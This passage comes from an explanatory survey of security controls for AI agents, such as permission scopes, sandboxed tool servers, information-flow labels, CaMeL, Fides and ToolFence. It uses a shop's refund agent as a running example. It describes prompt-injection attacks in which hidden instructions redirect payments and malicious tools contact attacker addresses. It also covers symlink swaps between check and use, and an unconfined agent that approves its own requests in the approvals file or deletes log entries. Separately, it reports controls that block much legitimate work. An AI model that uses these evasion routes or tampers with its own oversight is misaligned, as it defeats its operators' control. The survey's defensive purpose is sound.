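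The rules were also developed on the benchmarks. A model wrote them over ten rounds using half of each benchmark's attack cases, and people reviewed them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, task completion fell to 10.0%. No attacks succeeded, but an agent that completes so few tasks is of little use to a shop. A business that adopted this approach would need to develop the rules on its own tickets and revise them when the work changed.

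### What a tool does after its call passes

ScopeGate and ActGov both check the call, which may not show what the tool actually does. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that offers Google Maps lookups. Its code builds a different internet address from a list of numbers. When the agent asks for details of a place, the server contacts that address instead of Google's. The tool's name, description and arguments all look normal, so they give a check in the harness no basis for refusing the call.

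Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the user's machine with all the user's permissions, so a malicious maps server could also read private files. AgentBound puts each server in a container, an isolated environment that holds only what someone has placed in it. A manifest lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves the details, such as one folder and one web address. The container then includes only that folder, and its firewall blocks connections to any other address, including the attacker's.

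AgentBound blocked both of the test servers that secretly changed their destination. It did not stop a server for telling the time whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The time server did nothing unusual. The model made the transfers through a different, permitted tool, so only a check on the recipient could have caught them. On ten other, deliberately vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped all the attacks on six, some of the attacks on one, and none on the other three.

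The manifest has to describe what the server should do, which may differ from what its code does. Bühler and colleagues built a tool that uses a model to write manifests from source code. For the servers altered to contact a different destination, they used manifests generated from the original code. A manifest generated from the altered code might have listed the attacker's address as something the server needed.

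The generated manifests were fairly accurate on honest servers. For 48 of these servers, 96.5% of the entries matched what a person had written. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is weaker evidence because it comes from asking the developers of 96 servers to review the manifests, and 74% of them never replied. About 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it.

### Clicks and commands

If the courier has no tool server and the support agent books collections through the courier's website, the harness receives calls such as `click(246, 1023)`. The button at those coordinates might be "Track parcel" today and "Cancel collection" after a redesign, so a rule about coordinates can't reliably control what the agent does.

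Blocking particular browser commands doesn't work well either. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from opening a website directly, but it reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result. They therefore check the requests the browser sends to websites, because placing an order on Amazon, for example, produces a request to a particular address whichever buttons the agent pressed.

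A website's developers publish a file that links each kind of request to an action, such as "view cart" or "place order", and policies refer to those actions. For a task like buying a coffee maker for under $50, a model picks from ready-made policies and fills in the amount. The model sees the user's request and the policies but no web pages, and the user confirms the result. The browser then blocks requests to unrelated sites.

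Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate as a browser extension, which is easy to install, but its protection depends on no other extension interfering with requests. Changing the browser itself would give a stronger guarantee, but somebody would have to maintain the modified version. A filter outside the browser is hard for the agent to avoid, but it is coarse and may affect other traffic on the machine.

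In a test of ceLLMate, 12 scripts simulated an agent under an attacker's full control by trying to delete projects, steal access tokens and carry out other attacks on GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent's task allowed it only to read and write comments on issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. Each script attempted something the policy prohibited, so the test couldn't show what happens when an attacker misuses a permitted action. An agent that may post comments can still post a harmful one. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates, often in their own formats.

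Agents that control a whole computer or phone combine clicks, typed commands and tool calls. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that converts all three into named functions. For a click, CSAgent finds the button at the click's coordinates and looks up which function it triggers. An operating-system service then checks the function against rules that developers prepared in advance.

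The rules for an action depend on the user's purpose. If the user asked for a clean-up, the agent may delete a file only if it is old and in a temporary folder. If the user asked to remove a particular file, the agent may delete only a file that the request named and that the system doesn't depend on. A model works out the purpose from the user's request, which attackers can't alter by planting text on a web page.

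Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks. This figure is based on the geometric mean of three attack success rates: 1.97% on AgentDojo, 1.21% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld and 0.11% on the command-line tasks of AgentBench. A geometric mean gives small values more influence than an ordinary average, which would be 1.10% here. CSAgent also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed while under attack from 53.75% to 35.48%, partly because the rules treated all online information as untrusted.

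CSAgent runs as a service in the operating system, but it relies on the agent's framework to request a decision before each function runs and then enforce it. Gong and colleagues assume that the framework works correctly. An attacker who took over the framework could skip the check.

### When the object changes between check and use

A check can also approve one thing while the system acts on another. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to this mismatch. In one example, six coding assistants asked for approval to write to what looked like a file in the user's project. It was a symbolic link, which is a file name that leads to another file. The approval dialog showed the link's name, but the assistants wrote to a file in the user's home directory.

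Even if a name refers to the right file during the check, somebody may redirect the name to a different file before the system opens it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The shop could create the same problem with a refund to "the customer's saved card". Suppose an attacker has got into the customer's account. The check runs while the saved card is still the one that paid, but the attacker then replaces it, and the payment company sends the money to the new card. The policy should therefore name the specific card that paid for the order, and the refund request should carry that card's identifier.

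Commey's system, ZTAC, follows this rule for coding agents. The operating system confines the agent so tightly that it can't open files, start programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a separate program called the broker, which handles each one in order:

1. The broker verifies the signature on the request and makes sure it is not a copy of an old one.
2. It follows every link to find the actual file, program or internet address.
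3. It applies the policy to what it found.
4. If the policy calls for a person's approval, it shows the reviewer the actual file and not the name the agent used.
5. It opens the file one folder at a time, refusing any link, and confirms that it has reached the file it approved.
6. It records the result.

When the agent asks the broker to run a program, the program runs under the same or stricter file rules, without network access. It also can't start other programs, so the agent can't leave something running in the background that swaps files during a later check.

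Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several designs. A list of allowed commands and destinations, of the kind deployed agents use, let 66 succeed. Adding a sandbox around the commands reduced this to 56. ZTAC let two succeed and held another 14 for a reviewer. Both successful attacks sent a secret key to a permitted address. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but one attack had encoded the key differently and the other had split it in half.

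In the comparison most useful to anyone relying on a harness check, the broker ran without confinement around the agent, and all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded. The agent could edit the approvals file to approve its own request, or delete entries from the log.

ZTAC blocked some legitimate work too. Under ZTAC, 43 of 46 single operations and four of seven longer workflows finished. All of them finished under the list of allowed commands, with or without the added sandbox. Building software often involves one program starting another, which ZTAC forbids. The attacks ran on one small project on a Mac, and Commey has not yet connected ZTAC to an ordinary commercial agent.

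These gaps are hard to eliminate even for someone looking for them. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC during development, and seven were of the type it was meant to prevent. In one, the agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer approved. The agent then pointed the link at a file of passwords and used the same approval to read it. Approvals now apply to the actual file rather than the link, work only once and expire after ten minutes.

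A similar problem occurs in the browser. Amazon's cart total may appear on the page but not in the order request, so ceLLMate has to store the last total it read. If the agent adds an item and checks out before the page updates, ceLLMate compares an old total with the spending limit. Meng and colleagues slow the agent down so that each change finishes before the next action. A reliable solution requires support from the website, and Amazon provides some by disabling the checkout button until the new total is ready.

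A check in the harness always leaves an interval between the check and the action, during which the records can change. For the shop's refunds, the payment company is best placed to eliminate this interval, because it can check the card and move the money in a single step.

### How a correct policy gets lost

A limit can be lost when one component passes it to the next, even if every component works. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the summary as the permitted content and Alice as the only recipient. It then requests a token from the mail service, but the closest scope available is permission to send mail, which doesn't restrict the content or the recipient.

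Suppose a user approves sending a summary to Alice, and the agent holds a token for sending mail. The mail service confirms that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, and covers sending mail. It doesn't enforce the user's limits on recipient and content, because nobody gave it those limits. If an injected instruction causes the agent to send the summary to Bob, or a confidential contract to Alice, the service delivers the message.

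Zhou and Zhang express what should hold as a containment condition:

*α*(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function *α* translates these effects into the policy's terms, so that a particular network request becomes "send this summary to Bob". ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls must allow only what the policy permits.

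In the example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains one kind of action, sending the summary to Alice. The token lets the agent send any message to anyone, including the summary to Bob, so the condition fails. It fails whether or not the agent ever writes to Bob, so the operator can find the problem before an attacker does. Progent's test for narrowing has a similar form, but it compares a new policy with an old one, while this condition compares a policy with the controls in use.

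Controls that are too strict still satisfy the condition. For example, a mail service that refused every message would pass, but the user would get no work done. An operator therefore has to test separately whether permitted actions go through.

The shop's payment token also fails the condition, because its `refunds:write` scope allows far more than an $80 refund on order 4431. Running ScopeGate's check in the custodian that holds the token would restore the limits, provided the agent has no other way to use the token.

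A program can verify the condition automatically, but only under demanding assumptions. Someone must write both the policy and the tools' effects in a formal language simple enough for the program to analyse. The translation *α* must include every effect a call could have. The environment must also prevent actions that bypass the controls, which is the purpose of confinement such as AgentBound's or ZTAC's.

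#### Tools with the wrong description

The assumption about effects is hard to meet because tools often do things that their descriptions leave out. Suppose the shop's order lookup tool gets an update and starts sending each customer's address to an analytics firm that the owner never approved. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so the policy still allows the call.

Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make elsewhere. An enforcement point could compare this list with the policy before allowing a call. If the contract includes effects the tool can't have, the check blocks legitimate work. If it leaves out a real effect, as an old contract for the order tool would, the check allows calls it should block.

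Somebody must therefore keep the contracts current. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing the code and network behaviour of successive versions of a tool and reviewing anything new. This is still a research direction, and it is hardest for outside services whose code the shop can't inspect. For a tool the shop runs itself, a firewall like AgentBound's offers some protection against a bad contract. The updated order tool could try to contact the analytics firm, but the connection would fail until somebody approved the new address. The firewall would not detect the tool misusing a destination it was already allowed to contact.

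### Added delay

Checks based on fixed rules are fast, usually taking far less time than a single call to a language model. A request that does no work takes 4.0 milliseconds through ZTAC's broker, nearly all of it spent saving a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request. Starting a Python program through the broker takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. AgentBound adds a few hundred milliseconds when a tool server starts and, on average, at most 0.6 milliseconds to each operation afterwards.

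In ceLLMate's tests, a series of page visits that normally took 13.93 seconds took 7.25% longer when the website's file listed 100 kinds of request, and 15% longer with 300. The visits were scripted, whereas a real agent would spend most of its time waiting for its model.

Checks that call a model can add more delay. CSAgent's reported average delay is 6.83%, but its delay on AgentDojo was 48.46%. A simple average over the three benchmarks would be above 16% even if the other two had added no delay. CSAgent limits the delay by calling a model once per user request, while the agent is already planning. For comparison, Gong and colleagues built an agent that had a model write and apply rules before every action, and its delay on AgentDojo was 103.98%. If a shop's support desk answers email, doubling a task from 20 seconds to 40 would hardly matter to the customer, but the shop would pay for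 the extra model calls.

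## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

Suppose the shop's owner gives the support agent another tool that opens the staff's private notes on a customer. In one note, an employee wrote that a man who keeps reporting cracked kettles is probably committing fraud. In his next email, the man asks the agent to include everything the shop has on file about him. The policy allows the agent to read the notes and to reply to this customer. A check on each call approves both, because it has access to the text of the reply but not to any record of where that text came from.

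The decision point can stop the reply only if it has a record of what the agent read before writing it. Whether a payment exceeds the $1,000 daily limit also depends on what other copies of the agent have already paid out that day.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything a program derives from that data. The method goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using two kinds of label. A secrecy label lists who may read a piece of data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have written it.

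Labels combine whenever the data does. If a program merges two documents *x* and *y*, only people who could read both may read the result:

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The order record might have the readers {owner, manager, customer}, while the private notes have {owner, manager}. A draft based on both has only the readers they share, {owner, manager}, so the agent can't send it to the customer. Similarly, a draft based on the order record and the customer's email is untrusted because the email is untrusted, even if most of the draft came from the record.

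Language models complicate this because it is hard to tell which parts of a conversation influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues cautiously give each answer the combined labels of everything in the conversation. Once the agent has read the private notes, every later reply in that conversation carries their secrecy label, even one that only gives a delivery date.

The system then applies two rules before a tool call runs. The trust rule allows an action with real consequences, such as a refund, only if trusted data led to it. The secrecy rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is on its list of readers. The secrecy rule alone would not stop an injected instruction, but it would limit what an attacker could get out. With only the trust rule, the agent could still send secrets, though only on a trusted instruction.

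Someone has to be able to relax the labels, or the agent could do very little. *Declassification* releases secret data to new readers, and *endorsement* lets untrusted data influence a protected decision. Zhou and Zhang note that the policy determines when either may happen. In the shop, a manager could read a draft, delete the remark about fraud and release the rest. The customer can't authorize the release, even by writing that the manager has agreed.

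The guarantee covers data that the agent sends, but not what an outsider can infer from its behaviour. If the agent delays refunds only for customers with a fraud note, a customer who has to wait can guess that the note exists. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require banning almost every outgoing call after the agent reads secret data.

Labels can also get lost when the harness summarises a long conversation to shorten it. Shah and Kathrotia point out that later checks then have no labels to check. If the summary instead takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one customer email makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

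Access control is harder still for agents that serve several people. In Silverlock's example, Alice and Bob use the same agent, but only Alice may see revenue figures. If the agent stored an answer prepared for Alice and reused it when Bob asked the same question, it would leak the figures. Silverlock reports no known widely deployed system that carries such labels from retrieval to delivery.

### CaMeL keeps the planner away from the data

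If untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses the actions, it can't make that model choose different actions. Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, introduced in 2025, on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together.

A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For a complaint about a broken item, the program might be:

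```
email  = read_email(ticket)
order  = ask_quarantined("Which order is this about?", email)
record = read_order(order)
issue_refund(order, record.price, record.card)
```

An instruction hidden in the email can change the value of `order`, but it can't add a line to the program.

A wrong value can still do damage, so the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy function, which allows or denies the call. Here the tag on `order` would show that the number came from a customer's email, and the policy could allow the call only if the order belongs to that customer.

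For some tasks, a policy that blocks an attack also blocks what the user asked for. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, attacked CaMeL in a smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message with a different ID. CaMeL carried out the correct plan with the wrong ID and let the attacker in. A policy that refused any ID from a message would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the daughter out.

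*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports the newest detailed figures on CaMeL, which it tested as a rival to its own system. On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 66.3% to 43.1%. Each task took 81.7 seconds instead of 6.3, because CaMeL calls models repeatedly to write and run its programs. On AgentLAB, a benchmark where attackers spread their instructions over many steps, 35.2% of attacks still succeeded against CaMeL.

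### Fides hides data only when it has to

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model picks one tool call at a time. When a tool returns a result, Fides compares each part's label with the conversation's label. Parts that wouldn't change the conversation's label stay visible to the model. Fides stores the others in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.

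The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also ask a quarantined model to process the contents and put the answer in a new variable. If the main model needs to see the contents, it can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label and the model may lose access to some tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if there is one. The planning model has to learn whether a request exists, and only the untrusted emails can tell it. Fides handles this in five steps:

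1. The agent fetches the emails, and Fides stores their contents in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and the format permits only true or false.
3. The planning model opens that answer.
4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

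Fides includes the answer's format in its label. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit and a choice among *k* options at most log₂ *k* bits, but free text has no such limit. A policy can treat a true-or-false answer as trusted because one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction. An attacker who influences the answer can still cause a bogus meeting, and that influence grows with repeated questions, since ten true-or-false answers can steer the agent along 1,024 different paths.

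Fides's published results are from 2025 and used GPT-4o, so they are out of date. Without policy checks, 152 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only altered text the agent passed on, such as one that makes a summary come out empty. They had also marked every field that the benchmark uses for attacks as untrusted, so no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field. An organization that labels its own data won't have that advantage.

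In the reported results, Fides completed 50.0% of its tasks and an ordinary agent under the same checks completed 41.9%, a difference of about 8 percentage points. A team deciding whether to adopt Fides would care more about the comparison with an agent running without checks, which completed 84.3%. All three figures are averages over the benchmark's four environments.

### SEAgent looks for forbidden paths

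Tracking every value is a lot of work, and some systems record only which steps led to which. SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, builds a graph as the agent works. Each user, agent, tool call and database is a point, and arrows show where information went between them. Developers label each tool in advance with what it acts on, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or could contain an outsider's text.

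A rule describes a path through the graph. One of SEAgent's rules blocks an email if any earlier tool in the path returned highly sensitive personal data, however many steps earlier. Another blocks a sensitive change if an earlier tool returned unfiltered outside text. A path can run through several agents, so an untrusted agent can't get around a rule by asking a trusted one to act for it.

Because the labels belong to tools, SEAgent can't detect whether the private data ended up in the email. If the shop labelled its order lookup as highly sensitive, the email rule would block nearly every reply. Reader labels would let an order's details go to the customer who placed it. SEAgent's rules can also test a call's arguments, so the shop could write an exception for emails to that customer's address. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default,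 so a missing rule can let a harmful call through.

Ji and colleagues clear both the graph and the agent's context after each request. If they kept the graph, a web search in the morning could block a harmless request in the afternoon. If they cleared only the graph, an instruction from the search could stay in the conversation and take effect later without leaving a trace. When a new request needs earlier information, a memory component retrieves it along with its path.

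No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, compared with 39.1% against the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured wrongly blocked tasks on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools, and two (5.13%) of those that used more. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would allow the kind of attack that the rule was meant to prevent.

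### ToolFence tracks stage, evidence and budget

Before the agent issues a refund, the shop may want to check that it has looked up the order, that the card number came from the order record, and that nobody has already used the permission for this refund. Li and colleagues' ToolFence records all this outside the model in a Petri net, a diagram in which markers called tokens sit in places and a step can happen only when the right tokens are there.

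At the start, an isolated model turns the authenticated request into permissions before it can see any untrusted text. As with Progent, that request would have to be the shop's own instruction. Each permission names a tool, the required source of each sensitive argument, and how often the agent may use it. For an $80 refund on a toaster, the record might contain:

- **Stage:** the agent has found the order but not yet refunded it.
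- **Permission:** one refund, to the card named in the order record.
- **Evidence:** the results that tools have returned so far, including the order record and the customer's email.

When the agent proposes the refund, ordinary code checks the stage, the tool, the arguments and the remaining uses. Evidence can supply a value that a permission requires, but it cannot create a permission. If the email contains another card number, that number goes into the evidence, but a refund to that card still fails.

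Plans are often incomplete, so a separate model reviews requests for permissions that aren't in the record. If the model approves a request, the agent must propose the action again and go through the same checks.

With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the checks on arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed that rate, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

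Li and colleagues also measured how many unauthorised proposals got through as they added checks. In banking tasks, checking only the tool let through 89.3%. Also checking the source of each argument reduced this to 84.5%, adding the stage reduced it to 45.2%, and adding the number of uses reduced it to 6.0%. The researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated actions to the test set, so the last two drops are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. All the unauthorised proposals that still got through came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

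Slow attacks remain a weakness. On AgentLAB, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. The attackers scattered text over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permission.

### The Trust Ratchet removes permissions before a protected read

Under Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, part of the Agent Access Model, an agent that reads protected data loses the permissions that could leak it for the rest of the task. The rule works without tracking where the data goes.

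The timing has to be exact, because another copy of the agent may be working on the same task. When the agent requests protected data:

1. The harness fetches the data but keeps it from the model.
2. The system records a new, narrower set of permissions under a new version number.
3. Every enforcement point stops using the old version, discards stored decisions, and closes or rechecks open connections.
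4. Each one confirms that it has switched.
5. The harness gives the data to the model only after all of them have confirmed. If one fails to answer, the data stays blocked.

In the shop, an agent that opens the private notes could lose the ability to write free text to customers. The agent could still send a fixed message saying that a manager will be in touch. In Silverlock's accounting example, the message to the finance channel can hold only a status and some totals.

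Even a manager can't restore the lost permissions within the same task. Work that needs them has to start as a new task. Any protected data brought into the new task must keep a classification at least as strict as before, so the task starts with the restrictions already in place unless an authorised step has declassified the data.

When an agent starts a new task, the software that runs the model also has to discard the data it kept from the previous one. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of seven families of open models in which a server kept its internal working data after the harness had deleted part of a conversation. In 25 of 63 cases, the deleted part still changed a protected decision. Rebuilding that data from the remaining conversation fixed every case.

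The ratchet is simpler to inspect than a system of labels, but cruder. Once the agent has opened the notes, it can't write to the customer even about a delivery date. Silverlock states that a broad policy will block some harmless work, but doesn't report how much.

### Two agents and one daily limit

Suppose the shop has refunded $900 today and two copies of the agent each want to refund $80:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Refunded today |
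|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total, $900 | | $900 |
| 2 | | Reads the total, $900 | $900 |
| 3 | Finds that $980 is within the limit and pays | | $980 |
| 4 | | Finds that $980 is within the limit and pays | $1,060 |

Both agents followed the rule, but the shop is $60 over its limit. The shop could use Progent to lower the limit after each refund, but the total could still go over if both agents check before the new limit takes effect. Giving each agent its own $500 would work, but one could run out while the other still had money left.

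Zhou and Zhang's answer is to reserve the amount before paying, and to make the check and the reservation one indivisible step:

```
as one step:
    if refunded + reserved + amount <= 1000:
        reserved = reserved + amount
        ALLOW
    otherwise:
        DENY
```

For Agent A, the sum is 900 + 0 + 80 = 980, so the system reserves $80. For Agent B, it is 900 + 80 + 80 = 1,060, so the system refuses. This works even if both ask at the same moment, because the database finishes one request before it starts the other. When the payment company confirms A's refund, the $80 moves from `reserved` to `refunded`. If the company reports that the payment failed, the system releases the $80 and B can try again.

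### Retrying a refund that may have gone through

Sometimes the connection to the payment company times out after agent A sends its $80 refund, and the shop doesn't know whether the customer received the money. If the system releases the reservation and lets B pay, the day's total could still reach $1,060, but if it holds the reservation forever, B's customer never gets a refund. ToolFence keeps the reservation until someone finds out what happened, in this case by asking the payment company about the original request.

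A retry has to carry the same identifier as that request, or the payment company's duplicate detection won't recognise it. Older software usually retries by resending the same message. After a timeout, an agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the $80 into two refunds of $40 or using a different tool to issue store credit. If the harness derives the identifier from the arguments, each of these looks like a new payment. An ordinary program should therefore assign one identifier to the refund for this complaint and use it for every attempt to pay, whatever the agent changes. The shop also has to apply the identifier across tools, because the payment company won't know about the store credit.

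An approval can be used twice in the same way. Suppose a manager approves a $350 refund, and the harness crashes just after sending it. When the harness restarts, it finds the approval and obtains a new token for it. Each token works only once, but the approval has now produced two, so the customer gets $700. Shah and Kathrotia cite work that prevents this by having the token issuer keep a permanent count of the actions taken under each approval. The count can't be stored in the conversation, because restoring an earlier version of the conversation would erase it.

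Shah and Kathrotia planted faults of this and other kinds in 120 test runs. A log that recorded only tool calls caught 16.7% of them. Their full record, which included approvals, labels and restored states, caught 98.3% and raised no false alarms in 120 normal runs. They designed the record to catch these kinds of fault, so it would probably miss more in practice.

### What revocation can still stop

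If the owner finds out that a refund is fraudulent, what revocation can do depends on how far the refund has got:

| When the owner revokes | What it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the request | The refund, and any further reading of the customer's records | Use of records the agent has already copied, unless other rules restrict them |
| After the agent has submitted it | A retry | The original refund, unless the payment company can cancel it |
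| After money or data has left | Further refunds and messages | The completed refund or the delivered message |

Zhou and Zhang stress that revoking the grant after a timeout doesn't show whether the original refund went through. The shop should keep the $80 reserved until it knows, even though the agent is no longer allowed to retry. The shop can sometimes correct a completed refund with another payment, but it can't take back a private note once a customer has read it, so it makes sense to apply the strictest checks before data leaves.

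Revocation is also less clear when an agent has authority from more than one person. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent authorised as long as one independent chain of permission remains. If both the owner and a manager have authorised the payment agent, withdrawing the manager's grant leaves the owner's in force. This avoids disrupting other people's work, but an owner who wants the agent to stop has to withdraw both grants.

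### How much useful work these controls refuse

A common objection to these controls is that they keep the agent from doing its job, and there is good evidence of this for CaMeL. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a November test on newly generated attack cases, in which CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to be chance. The difference in successful attacks may be one against three, because all these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases.

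In the same test, no attacks succeeded on a set of older cases, even without a defence, because the model was recent enough to resist them. On those cases, an agent using CaMeL would have completed fewer tasks without preventing any additional attacks.

Still, 7.5% is a bad rate for a support desk that anyone can email. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 79% chance of getting at least one past PromptArmor. The chance would be 40% with CaMeL, so the shop would need its refund limits with either defense.

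ToolFence's loss of two percentage points on AgentDojo shows that rules based on history don't have to reduce performance so much. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which one of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, describes CaMeL's performance loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Fides's results give this prediction some support. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, completed travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. But Qwen3-max, which is newer than either model, still lost about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete when it ran with CaMeL.

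Some refusals result from incomplete logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which history rules, applied to existing logs, flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The logs had no timestamps and rarely included approvals, so the rules could not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. Better logging would fix many of these errors without weakening any rule.

A better planner can also avoid some refusals. Prudentia, the system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), gives the planner the policies and labels in advance so that it can look for a plan they allow. If Prudentia has to ask a person, it distinguishes between permission to trust some data and approval of a particular action.

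An agent cannot complete a task if a rule forbids an action the task requires, however well it plans. In AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments, over 40% of tasks depend on what the agent finds in the data, such as a bill or a message with instructions. Costa and colleagues found that many of the banking tasks Fides failed were of this kind, and that the policy had blocked them as intended. Nearly all of a support desk's tasks are also of this kind. Under a rule that untrusted text may never lead to a refund, the agent would refuse every complaint, because every complaint arrives in a customer's email.

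The shop could use Fides's method of limited answers to relax that rule narrowly. A quarantined model would read the email and choose one of the customer's orders and one of four complaint types. Ordinary software would take the price and the card from the order record. For a customer with three orders, the email could lead to only 12 outcomes, and none of them would send money to a stranger. The customer could still lie about which item arrived broken, so the shop might want a photograph before it pays.

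## When to ask a person

Suppose a customer wants $350 back for an espresso machine that never worked. The shop's policy stops the AI agent from issuing the refund and sends the request to a manager. This protects the shop only if the manager reads the request, and people read less carefully as requests pile up, so the owner has to choose which actions are important enough to send to a manager.

### Sorting actions into allow, ask and deny

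A workable rule uses three facts about an action: whether the shop can undo it, the most it could cost, and who outside the shop would receive money or data.

1. Deny the action if the policy forbids it, or if it would send money or data to someone with no claim to them.
2. Otherwise, allow it if the shop can undo it and nothing leaves the shop. Also allow it if it costs no more than a limit the owner has set and reaches only the customer concerned.
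3. Ask a person about everything else.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Most it could cost | Who outside receives something | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up this customer's order | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Nobody | Allow |
| Tell the customer the delivery date | No | Very little | This customer | Allow |
| Refund $60 to the card that paid | No | $60 | This customer | Allow |
| Refund $350 to the card that paid | No | $350 | This customer | Ask a manager |
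| Send a reply based on the staff's private notes | No | Hard to estimate | This customer | Ask a manager |
| Refund a different card | No | The whole refund | Possibly a stranger | Deny |
| Email the customer list to an outside address | No | Every customer's data | A stranger | Deny |

If reversibility were the only test, the shop would have to approve every email reply, because it can't take back a sent email. The shop also needs the $1,000 daily limit in addition to the cost limit, or an attacker could collect many small refunds without anyone reviewing them.

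An owner with hundreds of tools might want a model to sort them into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that did this using the tools' names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a user who had forbidden a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Somebody should check the model's sorting by hand before relying on it.

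### What the request should show

For the espresso machine, the manager might see this:

```
Refund $350 to the card that paid for order 4502 (ending 5518)
Reason    Customer reports that the machine never worked; photo attached
Effect    The money leaves at once and the shop can't recall it
          Today's refunds rise from $410 to $760
Valid     Once, until 17:00, unless the bank reverses the payment first
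Instead   Refund $200 | Send a replacement | Refuse this refund
          | Refuse any refund on this order
```

When an agent asks a person to approve a command, the most important information is what the command will do, and existing tools often leave it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 31 of them, the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

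An ordinary program should fill in the request's amount, recipient and effect from the actual call and the shop's records. If the model writes the summary, the manager may approve something different from what the call does. The customer's reason is only the customer's claim, so the request should label it as one.

*Janus* (2026), a record-keeping system with the same name as the preference system mentioned earlier, shows the danger of a wrong description. In two sets of test runs, a simulated approver agreed to every loan. A fixed check still refused the loans that the model had declared as above the limit, 20 in the first set and 21 in the second. But the system paid four loans in the first set and three in the second whose declarations understated the request.

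The approval must then apply only to what the manager saw. In Silverlock's design, the software freezes the complete request, checks it, and runs that same request. SUDP, Zhou and Zhang's protocol, ties the approval to a standard description of the operation, and the custodian that holds the credentials carries out only an operation that matches it. If the agent changed $350 to $400 after the approval, it would need a new one. The software must also recheck the bank's records just before paying.

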